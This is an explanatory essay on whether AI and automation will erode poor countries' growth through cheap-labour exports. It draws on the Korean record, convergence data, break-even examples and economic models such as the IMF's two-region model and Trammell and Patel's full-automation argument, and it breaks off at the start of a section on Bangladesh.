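# AI, the loss of cheap-labour growth and the risk of a two-tier world of states

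## How poor countries grew by exporting cheap labour

Export-led growth comes from selling to richer markets. A country begins with goods that need a lot of cheap labour, such as clothing, shoes or toys, and moves on to products that are harder to make as its workers and firms gain skills. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all became far richer this way, and almost every country that has kept up rapid growth since 1950 has relied on exports of some kind. "Poor countries" here means economies below the World Bank's high-income line, which range from Malawi to Brazil.

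Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that once needed a human mind, has put growth through cheap-labour exports in doubt. If a robot can sew a shirt, or a program can answer a customer's call, for less than a worker in Dhaka or Manila costs, foreign companies have little reason to send the work there. Some writers expect two tiers of states: a few that build the most capable AI or control something needed to build it, and many that depend on those few for income and even for the safety of their citizens. Whether the forecast is sound depends first on what cheap labour did for the countries that escaped poverty.

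### South Korea's climb

When the Korean War ended in 1953, South Korea had an income of $67 a person, hardly any infrastructure and few natural resources. By 2020 income per person had reached $33,000, according to *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. American prices rose nearly tenfold over that period, so the real gain was closer to fiftyfold than to the nominal five-hundredfold. It was still one of the fastest rises of any country in history.

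Korean exporters started in the 1960s with wigs, plywood and clothing. Steel and ships followed in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s, and by the end of the century Korean firms were selling cars and memory chips all over the world. The government of Park Chung-hee, president from 1963 to 1979, pushed hard for this shift. Korea built steel mills and refineries although it had to import its iron ore and oil.

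Each stage helped to pay for the next. Sewing workshops needed little capital, so a poor country could start with them and put the profits towards machines for more difficult work. As factories competed for workers, wages rose until sewing shirts in Seoul was no longer profitable. The orders then went to a poorer country, which began the same process.

### What a low wage is worth

Buyers care about unit labour cost, which is the wage divided by output per worker, or the cost of the labour in one shirt. A garment worker in a poor country may earn $3 a day against an American's $150. AI Frontiers concludes that this 50-to-1 gap makes the poor country's advantage inevitable, but it leaves out how many garments each worker makes. In the table below, only the two wages come from the essay. The other numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

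| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | $150 | $3 |
| Shirts per worker per day | 100 | 10 |
| Labour cost per shirt | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| Cloth, machines, power, management | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Freight and tariffs | none | $0.50 |
| Cost of a delivered shirt | $5.50 | $4.80 |

The 50-to-1 wage gap translates into a 5-to-1 gap in labour cost per shirt and a gap of about 13% in the total cost of a shirt. If each worker in the poor country made only two shirts a day, labour would cost $1.50 a shirt, the same as in America, and freight would make the poor country the more expensive supplier. Power cuts and slow ports can also erase its cost advantage. That advantage is small enough that labour-saving machines in the rich country's factory could eliminate it.

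Low wages and low output per worker usually go together. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does Per Capita Income Differ So Greatly across the World?* (2026) summarises research that traces income gaps between countries to differences in capital, skills, productivity and institutions. Those differences also limit how much each worker produces, so a poor country may have no labour-cost advantage across its economy as a whole. It has one only in products where the gap in output per worker with richer countries is smaller than the gap in wages. Sewn goods meet this condition, unlike aircraft, because each sewing machine needs one operator and is much the same everywhere. Many countries have therefore begun by exporting goods such as shirts and wigs.

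### What the exports did

Labour-intensive exports did three jobs at once, and it is hard to think of another industry that does all three.

Exports earned hard currency, such as dollars, that foreign sellers accept. A country that wants to industrialise has to import machines, fuel and chemicals, and it can pay for them only by exporting, borrowing or using money its emigrants send home. Borrowing without enough exports is dangerous. Sri Lanka, for example, ran down its reserves and defaulted in 2022.

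Export factories employed very large numbers of people. A garment factory can hire farm workers with a few years of schooling and have them producing within weeks, and because its customers live abroad, low local incomes don't limit hiring. Moving someone from a crowded family plot to a factory raises national income even if nobody in either place gets better at the work. In some of the early industrialisers, factories came to employ as much as a third of the workforce.

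Assemblers also learned precision, supervisors learned quality control, and some of them left to start firms or train others. This learning is the most important of the three functions and the hardest to prove. Good firms are the most likely to win foreign orders in the first place, so comparing exporters with other firms is not enough to establish whether exporting made them better.

In *Exporting and Firm Performance*, the economists David Atkin, Amit Khandelwal and Adam Osman randomly chose which small rug workshops in Egypt would get the chance to fill orders from buyers in rich countries. Because the choice was random, later differences between these workshops and the rest can be attributed to exporting. The workshops with foreign orders reported profits 16 to 26% higher than the others and made much better rugs, though they produced fewer per hour.

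Although their output per hour fell, the exporters seem to have become more skilled, rather than simply being paid more by foreigners for slow, careful work that any of the weavers could have done. When the researchers asked workshops in both groups to weave an identical rug from the same materials on the same equipment, the exporters' rugs were better and took no longer to make. The quality of the exporters' rugs had also improved over successive orders, most on the points that buyers had commented on.

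The experiment is good evidence that people learn by exporting. But it covered only very small firms in one craft, and a profit gain of about a fifth is a much smaller change than Korea's transformation. The experiment also did not measure whether the skills spread to anyone else.

### Was it really the wages?

In *The Narrowing Path*, Goldberg and Ruta (2026) argue that cheap labour alone does not explain this growth. Standard trade models, even elaborate ones, predict only modest gains from specialising in what a country makes cheaply, far too small to account for South Korea's growth. Goldberg and Ruta attribute the rest to slower effects of trade. Large foreign markets let firms grow big enough to use modern technology, demanding customers and foreign partners passed on know-how, and trade agreements tied governments to reforms in areas such as investment and competition.

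Politics helped too. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Convergence* (2026), argues that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under conditions that the Cold War created. The United States wanted strong allies, so it gave them protection, aid, military orders, technology and access to its market, and tolerated their trade barriers. They also had unusually capable governments. Many countries with equally low wages had none of these advantages and stayed poor.

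Low wages were not enough for poor countries to grow through exports, but they may have been necessary. A factory with no track record, unreliable power and untrained staff can offer foreign buyers only a low price for the first few years. Factories learned after they got their first orders. If AI takes away buyers' reason to place those orders, a country would need some other way to start, and nothing in Goldberg and Ruta's argument suggests that one would be easy to find.

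### How far poor countries have caught up

Convergence, or catch-up growth, occurs when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones and the income gap narrows. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicted it because an extra machine adds more output where machines are scarce, so investment should earn the highest returns in poor countries. But from 1960 to 2010 rich countries typically grew faster than middle-income ones, which grew faster than the poorest, as Johnson and Papageorgiou show in VoxEU's *It's too soon for optimism about convergence*. American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990.

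*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that poor countries had been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s, mainly because they were growing faster and more steadily. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) dated actual convergence from 2000 and attributed it partly to slower growth in rich countries. An article reproduced on the website of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports that the gap widened by 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 and narrowed by 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. Much of the change came from fewer economies shrinking. In the 1980s, 42% of low-income countries had negative average growth, compared with 16% in the 2000s and 2010s.

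Economists estimate the convergence rate by plotting each country's growth against the logarithm of its starting income and measuring the slope. At a rate of 0.7%, a country with a sixteenth of American income grows about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the United States, but this advantage shrinks as the gap does, so the country would still need about a century to reach a quarter of American income. *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025) compares the newer estimate with the older "iron law" of 2% a year, at which the same rise would take about 35 years. *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* (Mendez, 2026), a set of teaching slides from Nagoya University, gives a rate of only 0.36% a year since 2000, at which it would take about 190 years.

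In *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (January 2026), Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian revised the optimistic view in their earlier paper. According to *Is GDP a kind of factory*, a LessWrong essay that disputes their method, they now say that the trend has reversed and poor countries are falling behind again. The catch-up of the 2000s did happen, but the three economists no longer believe it marked a new era.

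Income gaps among 204 countries narrowed during the 2000s but stopped narrowing in the mid-2010s, according to a column reposted by Today in the Markets. The World Bank expects that by 2028 developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without closing any of the income gap with rich countries, thesythesis.ai reports in *The Two Exceptions* (2026). Brazil's income per person fell from 30.8% of the American level in 2011 to about 26% in 2019 and has stayed there, according to Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*. Growth per person has averaged 0.8% a year in Sub-Saharan Africa since 1990, compared with more than 6% in East Asia, Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros report in *Are the Poorest Catching Up?*.

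India is the main exception, and it has more people than dozens of smaller countries combined. Its income per person, adjusted for prices, reached $10,039 in 2025, nearly five times the 1990 level, according to *India is on the Move* (Tabarrok, 2026). China was at that level in late 2009, and India is now growing faster than China. Extreme poverty fell from 47.5% of Indians in 1993 to 2.6% in 2023. Convergence looks fairly strong when countries are weighted by population, although it seems to have stopped when each country counts equally. Tabarrok acknowledges, however, that India has industrialised more slowly than China did. Its rise has therefore only partly followed the Korean route, and office work for foreign clients has played a large part in it.

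Oks and Williams, in *Long Slow Death of Global Development*, attribute most of the income growth outside East Asia in the boom years to the surge in raw-material prices from 2000 to 2015, which Chinese demand helped to drive, rather than to cheap labour. *Is GDP a kind of factory* argues that Solow's prediction of convergence was about machines, infrastructure and know-how per worker, while the usual test looks at gross domestic product. A copper exporter's national income can jump when the price of copper rises, even if the country has added no machines. The convergence figures are therefore a poor measure of how well exporting cheap labour worked, though they reflect the Korean route much better for Vietnam or Bangladesh than for Zambia.

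Parello and Venturini suggest why the poorest countries might miss out altogether. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost to adapt foreign technology, and the cost rises with the distance between its country and the leader. Past a certain distance, adoption is not worth the money. Using data for 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, they put the cut-off at roughly a quarter of American capital per worker. Only countries above it can absorb the leader's technology as they invest. If they are right, the main difficulty for poor countries is building up enough capital to reach the cut-off, which export earnings helped Korea to do.

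### Factory jobs that peak too early

The Korean route was getting harder well before AI became a concern. As countries grow richer, the share of their workers in factories normally rises, peaks and then falls. In Britain, Sweden and Italy it peaked at an income of around $35,000 a person in today's dollars, but in India and much of sub-Saharan Africa it peaked at about $1,800. Factory employment now peaks at a lower income, and at a lower share of all jobs, than it did in the early industrialisers, a pattern whose name the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik popularised in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016). In *Growing Pains?* (2021), Pande and Enevoldsen also note the lower peak share of jobs, and conclude that governments will have to redistribute more because factories will not spread the gains by hiring.

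In the early industrialisers, factories shed workers after labour had become scarce and expensive. By then most people were educated and lived in towns, and offices, shops and hospitals could take them on. A country at $1,800 a person has no such service economy, so people who cannot get factory work go into street trade or stay on the land. Manufacturing is also the sector in which poor countries have caught up most reliably, a result that Parello and Venturini trace to earlier work by Rodrik among others. A country whose factories stop hiring early therefore loses workers from the sector that was catching up.

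Economists disagree about why many poor countries lost factory jobs. Rodrik blames both trade and labour-saving technology, and finds that Asian countries and exporters of manufactures largely avoided the losses while Latin America suffered most. Oks and Williams stress East Asian competition, and think other poor regions lost much of their existing industry to it. Jobs that moved to China could move on to Africa or South Asia when Chinese wages get too high, but jobs lost to machines will not come back at any wage. Bangladesh has sold far more clothing without hiring many more workers, which suggests that machines already account for part of the loss.

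Goldberg and Ruta think that politics is now doing more harm than technology, and that automation has had limited and uneven effects so far. Rich countries have turned to subsidies and tariffs that favour production at home or in friendly states, and national-security rules are closing the channels through which Korea and Taiwan acquired foreign know-how. China is not taking the place of Western customers. Foreign direct investment in emerging markets fell from $731 billion in 2019 to $435 billion in 2023. If a poor country fails to industrialise in the 2030s, there will be several possible causes besides AI.

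### Six claims about AI

The case for a two-tier world takes this troubled route and adds AI. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, asks what would follow if AI changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Proenca expects exporting to get harder, capital to flow towards rich countries, and poor ones to get only a small lift from the first wave of AI that does mental work. The labour-intensive export model, on this view, "probably stops working". The full argument, from lost exports to unprotected citizens, has six parts:

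1. Low wages were the engine of catch-up growth. The Korean record supports this only if low wages mean the way in, with learning, foreign markets and capable government doing most of the work afterwards.
2. AI and robots remove the value of low wages in trade. For this to be true, machines must beat cheap workers on the cost of the finished product, and a machine that can merely do the task is not enough.
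3. AI's gains reach poor economies late. The length of the delay matters, and so does whether a late start leaves a lasting loss or one that a country can make up.
4. No other income replaces the lost exports. Minerals, farming, tourism, money from emigrants and sales to the home market are the obvious candidates.
5. Relying on foreign AI without leverage is dependency. Every country relies on foreign goods, so the claim needs some account of what makes AI different from imported oil or aircraft.
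6. States in that position cannot protect their citizens from people who use AI to do them harm, or from the companies and governments that control it.

Some of the claims could be true while others are false. If the second is false, exports survive and the fourth hardly matters. The fifth and sixth could be true even of a country that keeps growing, because a state can export plenty of shirts and still run its hospitals, tax office and police on software that a foreign company can switch off.

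## Why machines can cancel the advantage of low wages

A firm choosing between a worker and a machine for a task will usually pick whichever costs less per item. The worker's cost per item is the unit labour cost. The machine's is the yearly cost of owning and running it, divided by the number of items it makes that year. A machine that costs $20,000 a year and sews 100,000 seams costs 20 cents a seam. It will replace a worker whose labour costs 30 cents a seam, but not one whose labour costs 10 cents.

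Under this rule, low wages seem to protect well against competition from machines. This contradicts the second of the six claims, that AI and robots remove the value of low wages in trade. Whether low wages give this protection depends on where the machine is.

### Automation at home and automation abroad

Low wages slow automation in a poor country's own factories and offices. *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (Joseph Zeira, 1998) models the consequences. In the model, new machines save labour but need more capital, so firms buy them only in countries that are already highly productive. The machines make those countries more productive still, and a modest gap between countries grows into a large one. Workers in the poor country keep their jobs, but their wages stay low.

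*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) estimates how much work low-wage conditions shield from automation. A large language model judged, for 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, whether existing technology could credibly take over a meaningful part of the task there. The share of such "exposed" tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of tasks counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The model's judgements can't replace factory visits, but they improved predictions of firms' actual technology use in 11 of the 12 countries where the researchers tested them.

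How safe those 43% of tasks are depends on whether the work must be done near the customer. An American machine does not threaten a barber in Juba, because the barber's customers are there too. But a machine in Ohio can replace workers in a poor country who stitch shoes for American shops, even if no one in that country ever buys such a machine. Low wages do not stop this automation abroad, whether by customers or by rival suppliers. The firm in Ohio compares its machine with the price of an imported shoe, so once the machine is good enough, its cost limits what the exporter can charge and therefore what it can pay its workers.

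*Digitalisation and the future of African manufacturing* (Banga and te Velde, 2018), published by the London development think tank ODI, estimated that robots in furniture making would become cheaper than workers in the United States in 2023 and in Kenya eleven years later, in 2034. It also compared robots in the United States with workers in Kenya, and expected the American robots to be cheaper by 2033. Low wages would therefore stop protecting Kenya's exports a year before they stopped keeping robots out of its own workshops. The exact years were guesses about robot prices. The more useful result is that exports lose their protection no later than local jobs do, which is why ODI called it "overly optimistic" to count on robots staying expensive.

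### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory in a poor country spends $1.00 on labour and $0.60 on shipping and tariffs for each small item it makes. Materials cost the same everywhere, so the comparison leaves them out. A machine near the customer makes the same item for $2.50, and that cost halves every three years.

At first the exporter wins the order, at $1.60 against the machine's $2.50. After *t* years the machine's cost is $2.50 × 2^(−t/3), which falls to $1.60 after about 1.9 years. From then on the exporter can keep the order only by cutting its price. It cannot change the freight or the tariff, so the cut has to come from its labour costs.

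| Years from now | Cost at the machine near the customer | Shipping and tariff | Most the exporter can spend on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.50 | $0.60 | $1.90 |
| 1.9 | $1.60 | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.25 | $0.60 | $0.65 |
| 6 | $0.625 | $0.60 | $0.025 |

By year six only 2.5 cents per item is left for wages, and about two months later nothing is left. The exporter would then lose the order even if its staff worked for free. Lower starting wages help surprisingly little. If labour had cost 50 cents at the outset, the break-even point would have come after about 3.5 years, so halving the wage delays it by roughly twenty months.

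The result depends heavily on the machine's cost halving steadily. If that cost levelled off at $1.40, the exporter could keep spending 80 cents an item on labour indefinitely. Such a plateau is quite plausible for physical goods, because motors, steel and repair crews are unlikely to get cheaper as fast as software. Work delivered over the internet has no freight cost, so the ceiling on wages falls only as far as the machine's own cost. But the machine in that case is software, and its cost can fall very far.

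The exporter could buy the same machine. If it costs $100,000, lasts ten years and makes 50,000 items a year, a firm that borrows at 5% pays about $13,000 a year for it, or 26 cents an item. A firm that borrows at 15%, as many in poor countries must, pays nearly $20,000, or 40 cents an item. If power cuts idle the machine for a fifth of the year, that rises to 50 cents. Shipping each item overseas still adds 60 cents.

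Wages now have almost no effect on this calculation. Where the machine goes depends on interest rates, electricity, ports, spare parts and technicians, and poor countries are weak on most of them. In an interview with GDN, a network that supports development research, Banga similarly said that unreliable power, poor logistics and a lack of people who can maintain the equipment had held back digital technology in Africa. A country could still win orders through cheap, steady electricity and a good port rather than cheap labour, particularly for goods made from materials it mines or grows itself.

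### A two-country model

The break-even example covers one product and leaves out how wages, prices and investment respond. The standard model of those responses is by International Monetary Fund economists, in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020). It has a rich region and a poor region that make the same good from labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which here include AI software. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, makes workers more productive, while robots compete with them.

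Output in each region is

Y = A × K^0.35 × M^0.65

where K is ordinary capital, M is a blend of labour and robots, and A is overall productivity. Only A differs between the regions, and the economists set it so that income per person is 15 times higher in the rich one. Robots start out earning 4% of the rich region's income. A single number, the elasticity of substitution σ, describes how readily firms swap workers for robots when relative costs change. The model then gives a compact rule for where the robots are:

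(robots per worker, rich ÷ robots per worker, poor) = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3. The economists model "the AI revolution" as a doubling of robot productivity in both regions at once. Any harm to the poor region therefore has to come through a route other than unequal access to the technology, and they find three such routes.

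The share-in-production channel follows from the rule above. Doubling the productivity of robots helps an economy full of robots much more than one that has hardly any. With σ at 3, income per person in the rich region eventually rises by about 39%. The poor region also gains, but much less, so its relative loss is permanent. With σ at 1, both regions gain equally and the gap does not change.

Capital flows can make the poor region poorer in absolute terms for a while. Robots and the buildings that house them earn high returns in the rich region, so savings leave the poor region to pay for them. The poor region's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time, and with σ at 3 its output falls. Wages fall in both regions, but more in the poor one. Eventually capital builds up again and output ends higher than it began. By then the poor region's savers own some of the rich region's robots,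 and the interest lets the region consume more than it produces. If the poor region closes its borders to capital, it avoids most of the slump but gives up almost all of that later income. The model has a single household in each region, so it ignores the fact that a laid-off seamstress in Dhaka does not own shares in American robots.

Terms-of-trade losses appear only when the model includes a second good and divides workers into skilled and unskilled. Skilled workers are 30% of the labour force in the rich region and 2% in the poor one, so the poor region specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots replace unskilled workers, the price of that good falls, and investing in it becomes less attractive. In the rich region the benefit of better robots outweighs the lower price, and factories there make more of the good the region used to import. In the poor region the lower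 price outweighs the benefit, and if σ is high enough, income falls and never recovers. This is the only one of the three channels through which a poor country can end up permanently worse off than before.

The 2022 journal version by Alonso and colleagues kept all three results, so the value of σ matters. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 1% higher wages had about 1.65% more robots per factory worker, and two earlier studies of computer-related capital estimated σ at between 2.1 and 3.3. This evidence is suggestive at best, because rich countries also have large car industries, which would buy robots at almost any wage.

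The assumption that robots replace the unskilled may matter even more. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, if machines replaced skilled workers instead, the terms-of-trade effect would reverse, and the good that poor countries export would gain in relative value. By 2026, AI is much better at drafting contracts and writing code than at handling limp cloth, so it might even benefit a country that exports shirts and buys in software and legal advice. Countries that export office work are in a different position. The permanent loss in the model depends on cheap, capable machines for physical work.

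Physical work has resisted automation where labour is cheapest. Garg and colleagues found that physical machinery accounts for about 5% of exposed tasks in low-income countries, compared with about 25% in high-income countries, where the export customers live. This gives more protection to a brickmaker who sells locally than to a shoemaker who sells to Germany. Automation may also only be delayed, and nobody knows for how long, but another twenty years of garment exports would be worth a lot to Bangladesh or Ethiopia.

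*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) models 17 regions to 2050. It assumes that firms adopt new techniques only where doing so is profitable and that technology advances at roughly the American pace since 1980. In the simulation, automation raises 2050 output by 12.9% in Western Europe and 5.1% in the United States. Mexico produces 3.6% less than it would in a world without automation, because 9.2% less capital can operate there at a profit, and India, Brazil and Sub-Saharan Africa also end up worse off. Forcing Indian firms to automate anyway raises Indian output by 1.5% at most and leaves low- and middle-skilled Indians worse off.

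These losses are small, since a country growing at 5% a year makes up 3.6% in about nine months. The simulation probably understates the danger, because every region in it makes the same good, so export prices cannot collapse, and because AI may well move faster than technology did after 1980. Neither this simulation nor the IMF model includes learning by exporting, which was the most valuable thing Korea got from its factories. Still, automation could end catch-up growth only through a much stronger mechanism than capital leaving for richer countries.

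### Who gains when technology saves labour

Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) starts from the English economist David Ricardo's conclusion, late in life, that machinery could hurt workers. In Krugman's modern restatement, technology that strongly favours capital can push wages down even while it raises national income. Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to whole countries. If a country's main export is labour, a fall in world demand for labour lowers the price of what it sells.

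An innovation is labour-saving if it reduces the demand for labour at existing wages. In the simplest model, world output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, so workers receive a share 1−α of it. Automation is a small rise in α, which helps workers by raising total output but hurts them by shrinking their share. Firms start to find the new technique worthwhile when capital per worker, in the model's units, reaches 1, and workers lose overall if it is below e^(1/(1−α)).

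Suppose an innovation raises α, capital's share of income, from 0.35 to 0.36. With capital per worker at 2, world output rises by 0.7% but labour's total income falls by about 0.9%. With capital per worker at 10, output rises by 2.3% and labour's income by about 0.8%. The same innovation therefore hurts workers when capital is scarce but helps them when it is plentiful. When labour income falls, a poor country that sells only its labour and owns almost no capital has little other income to offset the loss, and no foreign government has a duty to compensate it.

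In the simple version of the model, workers do better in the long run. Higher returns on capital encourage people to save and build more machines until the return is back to normal. If labour is then the only input that cannot be increased, the gains from the new technology go to workers. If the model also includes land, minerals or scarce skills, the owners of those may take the gains instead. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a wage can never exceed the cost of a machine that does the same job, and in the long run all the gains go to the owners of natural resources.

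Resource-saving technology reduces demand for oil or copper, just as labour-saving technology reduces demand for workers. AI that halves the fuel a ship burns is good for the climate but bad for oil exporters. The two kinds of technology can have opposite effects on resource demand, however. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, automation that replaces workers increases demand for natural resources. Zambia, which exports copper, could therefore gain from the same robots that cause Bangladesh to lose its export orders.

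Korinek and Stiglitz's last worry is winner-takes-all markets. An AI program is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy, so one company can serve the whole world, and the data it collects from users makes it harder to displace. They fear that profits will concentrate in a few "superstar countries". They add that governments paid for much of the research behind earlier technologies and made it public, while companies own a large part of what is known about AI. Korea's engineers could learn steelmaking from foreign partners and published science, but Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that catching up in AI will be as easy.

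They acknowledge that little is known about the pace of change, and they do not forecast it. But they say that even a 10% chance of large labour-saving change would justify planning for it, and they think the chance is higher than that.

### Comparative advantage and cheaper imports

Economists' standard answer to such fears is that even if machines become better than people at everything, their lead will be larger in some tasks than in others, and people can specialise where it is smallest. Suppose a machine can make 100 shirts or 10 baskets in an hour, and a worker can make one shirt or one basket. Each basket made by the machine means ten fewer shirts, while each basket made by the worker means only one fewer. The worker can therefore get more shirts by making baskets and trading them, for up to ten shirts each.

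The argument from comparative advantage is correct, but it guarantees less than people tend to assume. If an hour of machine time costs $1 and the machine can make baskets for 10 cents each, the weaver earns at most 10 cents an hour. That buys ten shirts, ten times as many as she could sew for herself in that hour. It may buy very little rice, because the price of rice depends on land and water as well as on machines. Comparative advantage makes the weaver better off than if she had no trade with machine owners, but it doesn't guarantee that she is better off than last year, when the price of her work was still set by human labour. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a crowded country with little farmland that pays for its food by exporting simple manufactures. If machines push down the price of those manufactures, wages there could fall below the cost of food.

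The effect of cheaper imports depends on what a country imports. Countries that buy solar panels, phones and medicines gain when machines make them cheaper, and a copper exporter might gain a great deal. A country's terms of trade worsen only when its export prices fall further than its import prices. A shirt exporter that imports machinery, software and drugs might come out ahead even as shirt prices fall, but one that imports grain and oil is badly placed.

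*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) shows how cheap imports can raise a country's consumption while lowering its income. When an accounting firm in São Paulo hands its bookkeeping to a foreign AI agent, its customers are still Brazilian, but part of what they pay now goes abroad, and the country has to earn that money through exports. Suppose, to use invented numbers in the paper's formula, that a country spends 40% of its income on tradable goods and 60% on local services, and that foreign agents take 10% of what the services earn. If the country makes no more tradable goods than before, its income measured in those goods falls by about 13%. It would have to make 15% more of them to keep that income unchanged.

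Local services also get cheaper, so people may consume more while earning less. Whether they do depends on how much of the cost saving the foreign supplier keeps. Using Brazil's national accounts as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that if suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, extending the use of agents in local services reduces the value that Brazil itself adds, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporting industries the threshold is about 66%, because an exporter with lower costs can sell more abroad and pay for the agents from the extra revenue. These results apply once wages have hit a floor below which people stop taking jobs, so that workers displaced by agents cannot find other work. Above that floor, many would move to other jobs. For poor countries, this suggests that cheap foreign AI helps exporters more reliably than it helps everyone else, but exporters are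 also the firms that automation abroad puts at risk.

### When capital no longer needs labour

The most drastic claim about catch-up comes from an essay of December 2025. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that once machines can do essentially all work, poor countries will catch up more slowly or stop catching up altogether. (Philip Trammell is an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, is no part of the team behind the convergence papers.)

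Capital and labour are gross complements when machines need people to operate them. Adding machines then makes each one less valuable and each worker more valuable, so the share of income that goes to capital falls. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. If machines can run without people, capital and labour are gross substitutes. Extra machines then keep earning nearly as much as the earlier ones, and capital's share rises.

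Solow expected poor countries to catch up with rich ones because an extra machine adds most where machines are scarce, but this holds only while machines need people. Trammell and Patel think full automation would remove this advantage of poor countries, since an extra machine would be worth about as much in Norway as in Nigeria. Output would then be proportional to capital. If two countries saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, their capital would grow at the same rate, and a country that started with a twentieth of the other's capital per person would always have a twentieth of the other's income per person. Trammell and Patel make a partial exception for countries rich in the resources that an automated economy needs, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

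Poor countries' record of catching up with rich ones is short, recent and possibly already over. The claim that the poorest countries have on average outgrown the richest for about 75 years is therefore too generous, and poor countries have less catch-up growth to lose than it implies.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that countries save equal shares of their income. If each dollar of capital yields 30 cents of output a year, a poor country that saves 40% of its income grows 6 percentage points a year faster than a rich one that saves 20%, and would close a 20-to-1 gap in about 50 years. Several East Asian countries have saved at such high rates. But very poor people find it hard to save much, and Trammell and Patel expect large investors to earn higher returns than small ones, which would make it harder for poor countries to catch up.

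It also matters whether one counts what a country produces or what its people earn. Trammell and Patel think robot factories could go anywhere, including places with few or uneducated people, because they would not need local workers. A poor country with sun, space and low taxes might host many of them, and its output could rise sharply. But the profits would go to the owners, and since the factories would pay hardly any wages, the country would keep little beyond the tax and rent it could charge.

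### Will people remain the bottleneck?

All of this depends on full automation. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date for it of just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. Progress since then makes those dates look too late. Some economists doubt that capital will ever be a good enough substitute for labour.

Their evidence is mostly historical. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour in the American economy. Trammell and Patel themselves cite it against the French economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that capital was already a substitute. But Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* describes work by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that found substitution to be easy, on the view that cheaper capital goods had reduced labour's share of income.

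These estimates measure something different from the elasticities of 2 to 3 in the IMF model, so the two need not conflict. The 77 studies mostly concern capital as a whole, which includes warehouses, lorries and office blocks. The IMF model treats that capital as a complement to labour and adds a new kind that competes with labour. The older estimates cannot show how large the new kind will become.

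If some important work still needs people, AI would make everything else cheap, spending would shift towards that work, and its wages would rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect, the usual explanation for why haircuts get more expensive as factories get better. Trammell explored how far it could go in a later Forethought essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people who get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from things they want a human to provide, such as live music. With one unit of human work available, labour earns about 9% of income when there is one unit of machine goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. Because people have had enough of everything else, even a mild taste for human performance can come to dominate the economy.

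Trammell does not expect this to happen. Other things, such as land and fast transport, will also stay scarce, and people may never tire of spending on longer lives or military power. Time spent at a human concert is also time away from machine-made entertainment that might be far better. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American output.

The more immediate problem for poor countries is that higher pay for human work may not reach their workers. A shortage of human carers in Chicago raises carers' pay there, but it does not help a worker in Malawi unless she can move to Chicago, serve visitors in Malawi or do the job remotely. Wages could rise where rich customers live even as demand for exported labour disappears. The Baumol effect is a good reply to the fear that human work in general will lose its value, but a much weaker one to the fear that poor countries will lose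 the chance to grow through low-wage exports.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that easier substitution of machines for people need not eliminate labour income, because capital's share of income can rise a long way without approaching 100%. For it to reach 100%, either machines must become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must accumulate for ever without its return falling below what savers demand. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet. If next year's AI makes this year's obsolete, investors need a higher return to cover the loss, so they stop adding capital sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might climb to 50%, 60% or 70% and then settle.

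That is a persuasive reply to the claim that catch-up will end, but catch-up could still slow seriously. In Solow's model, a country closes a fraction of the remaining gap to its long-run level each year. That fraction is labour's share of income multiplied by the sum of population growth, technical progress and depreciation. If the sum is 6% and labour's share is two-thirds, a country closes 4% of the gap each year and is halfway to its long-run level in about 17 years. If labour's share falls to 30%, the lower end of Albrecht's range, the country closes 1.8% a year and takes about 39 years to get halfway. The complete stop that Trammell and Patel predict happens only if labour's share falls to zero.

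## What automation has done to factory exports

Bangladesh is a good place to look for what automation has done to poor countries' exports so far, because it depends heavily on one labour-intensive industry. Its garment factories employ about 4 million people, earn more than 80% of its export revenue and contribute roughly 11% of its GDP, according to *Why Bangladesh could be last hurrah for Asia's development model* (Dong, 2026). Taxes from the industry help pay for public schools and basic healthcare.

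### More exports, no more jobs

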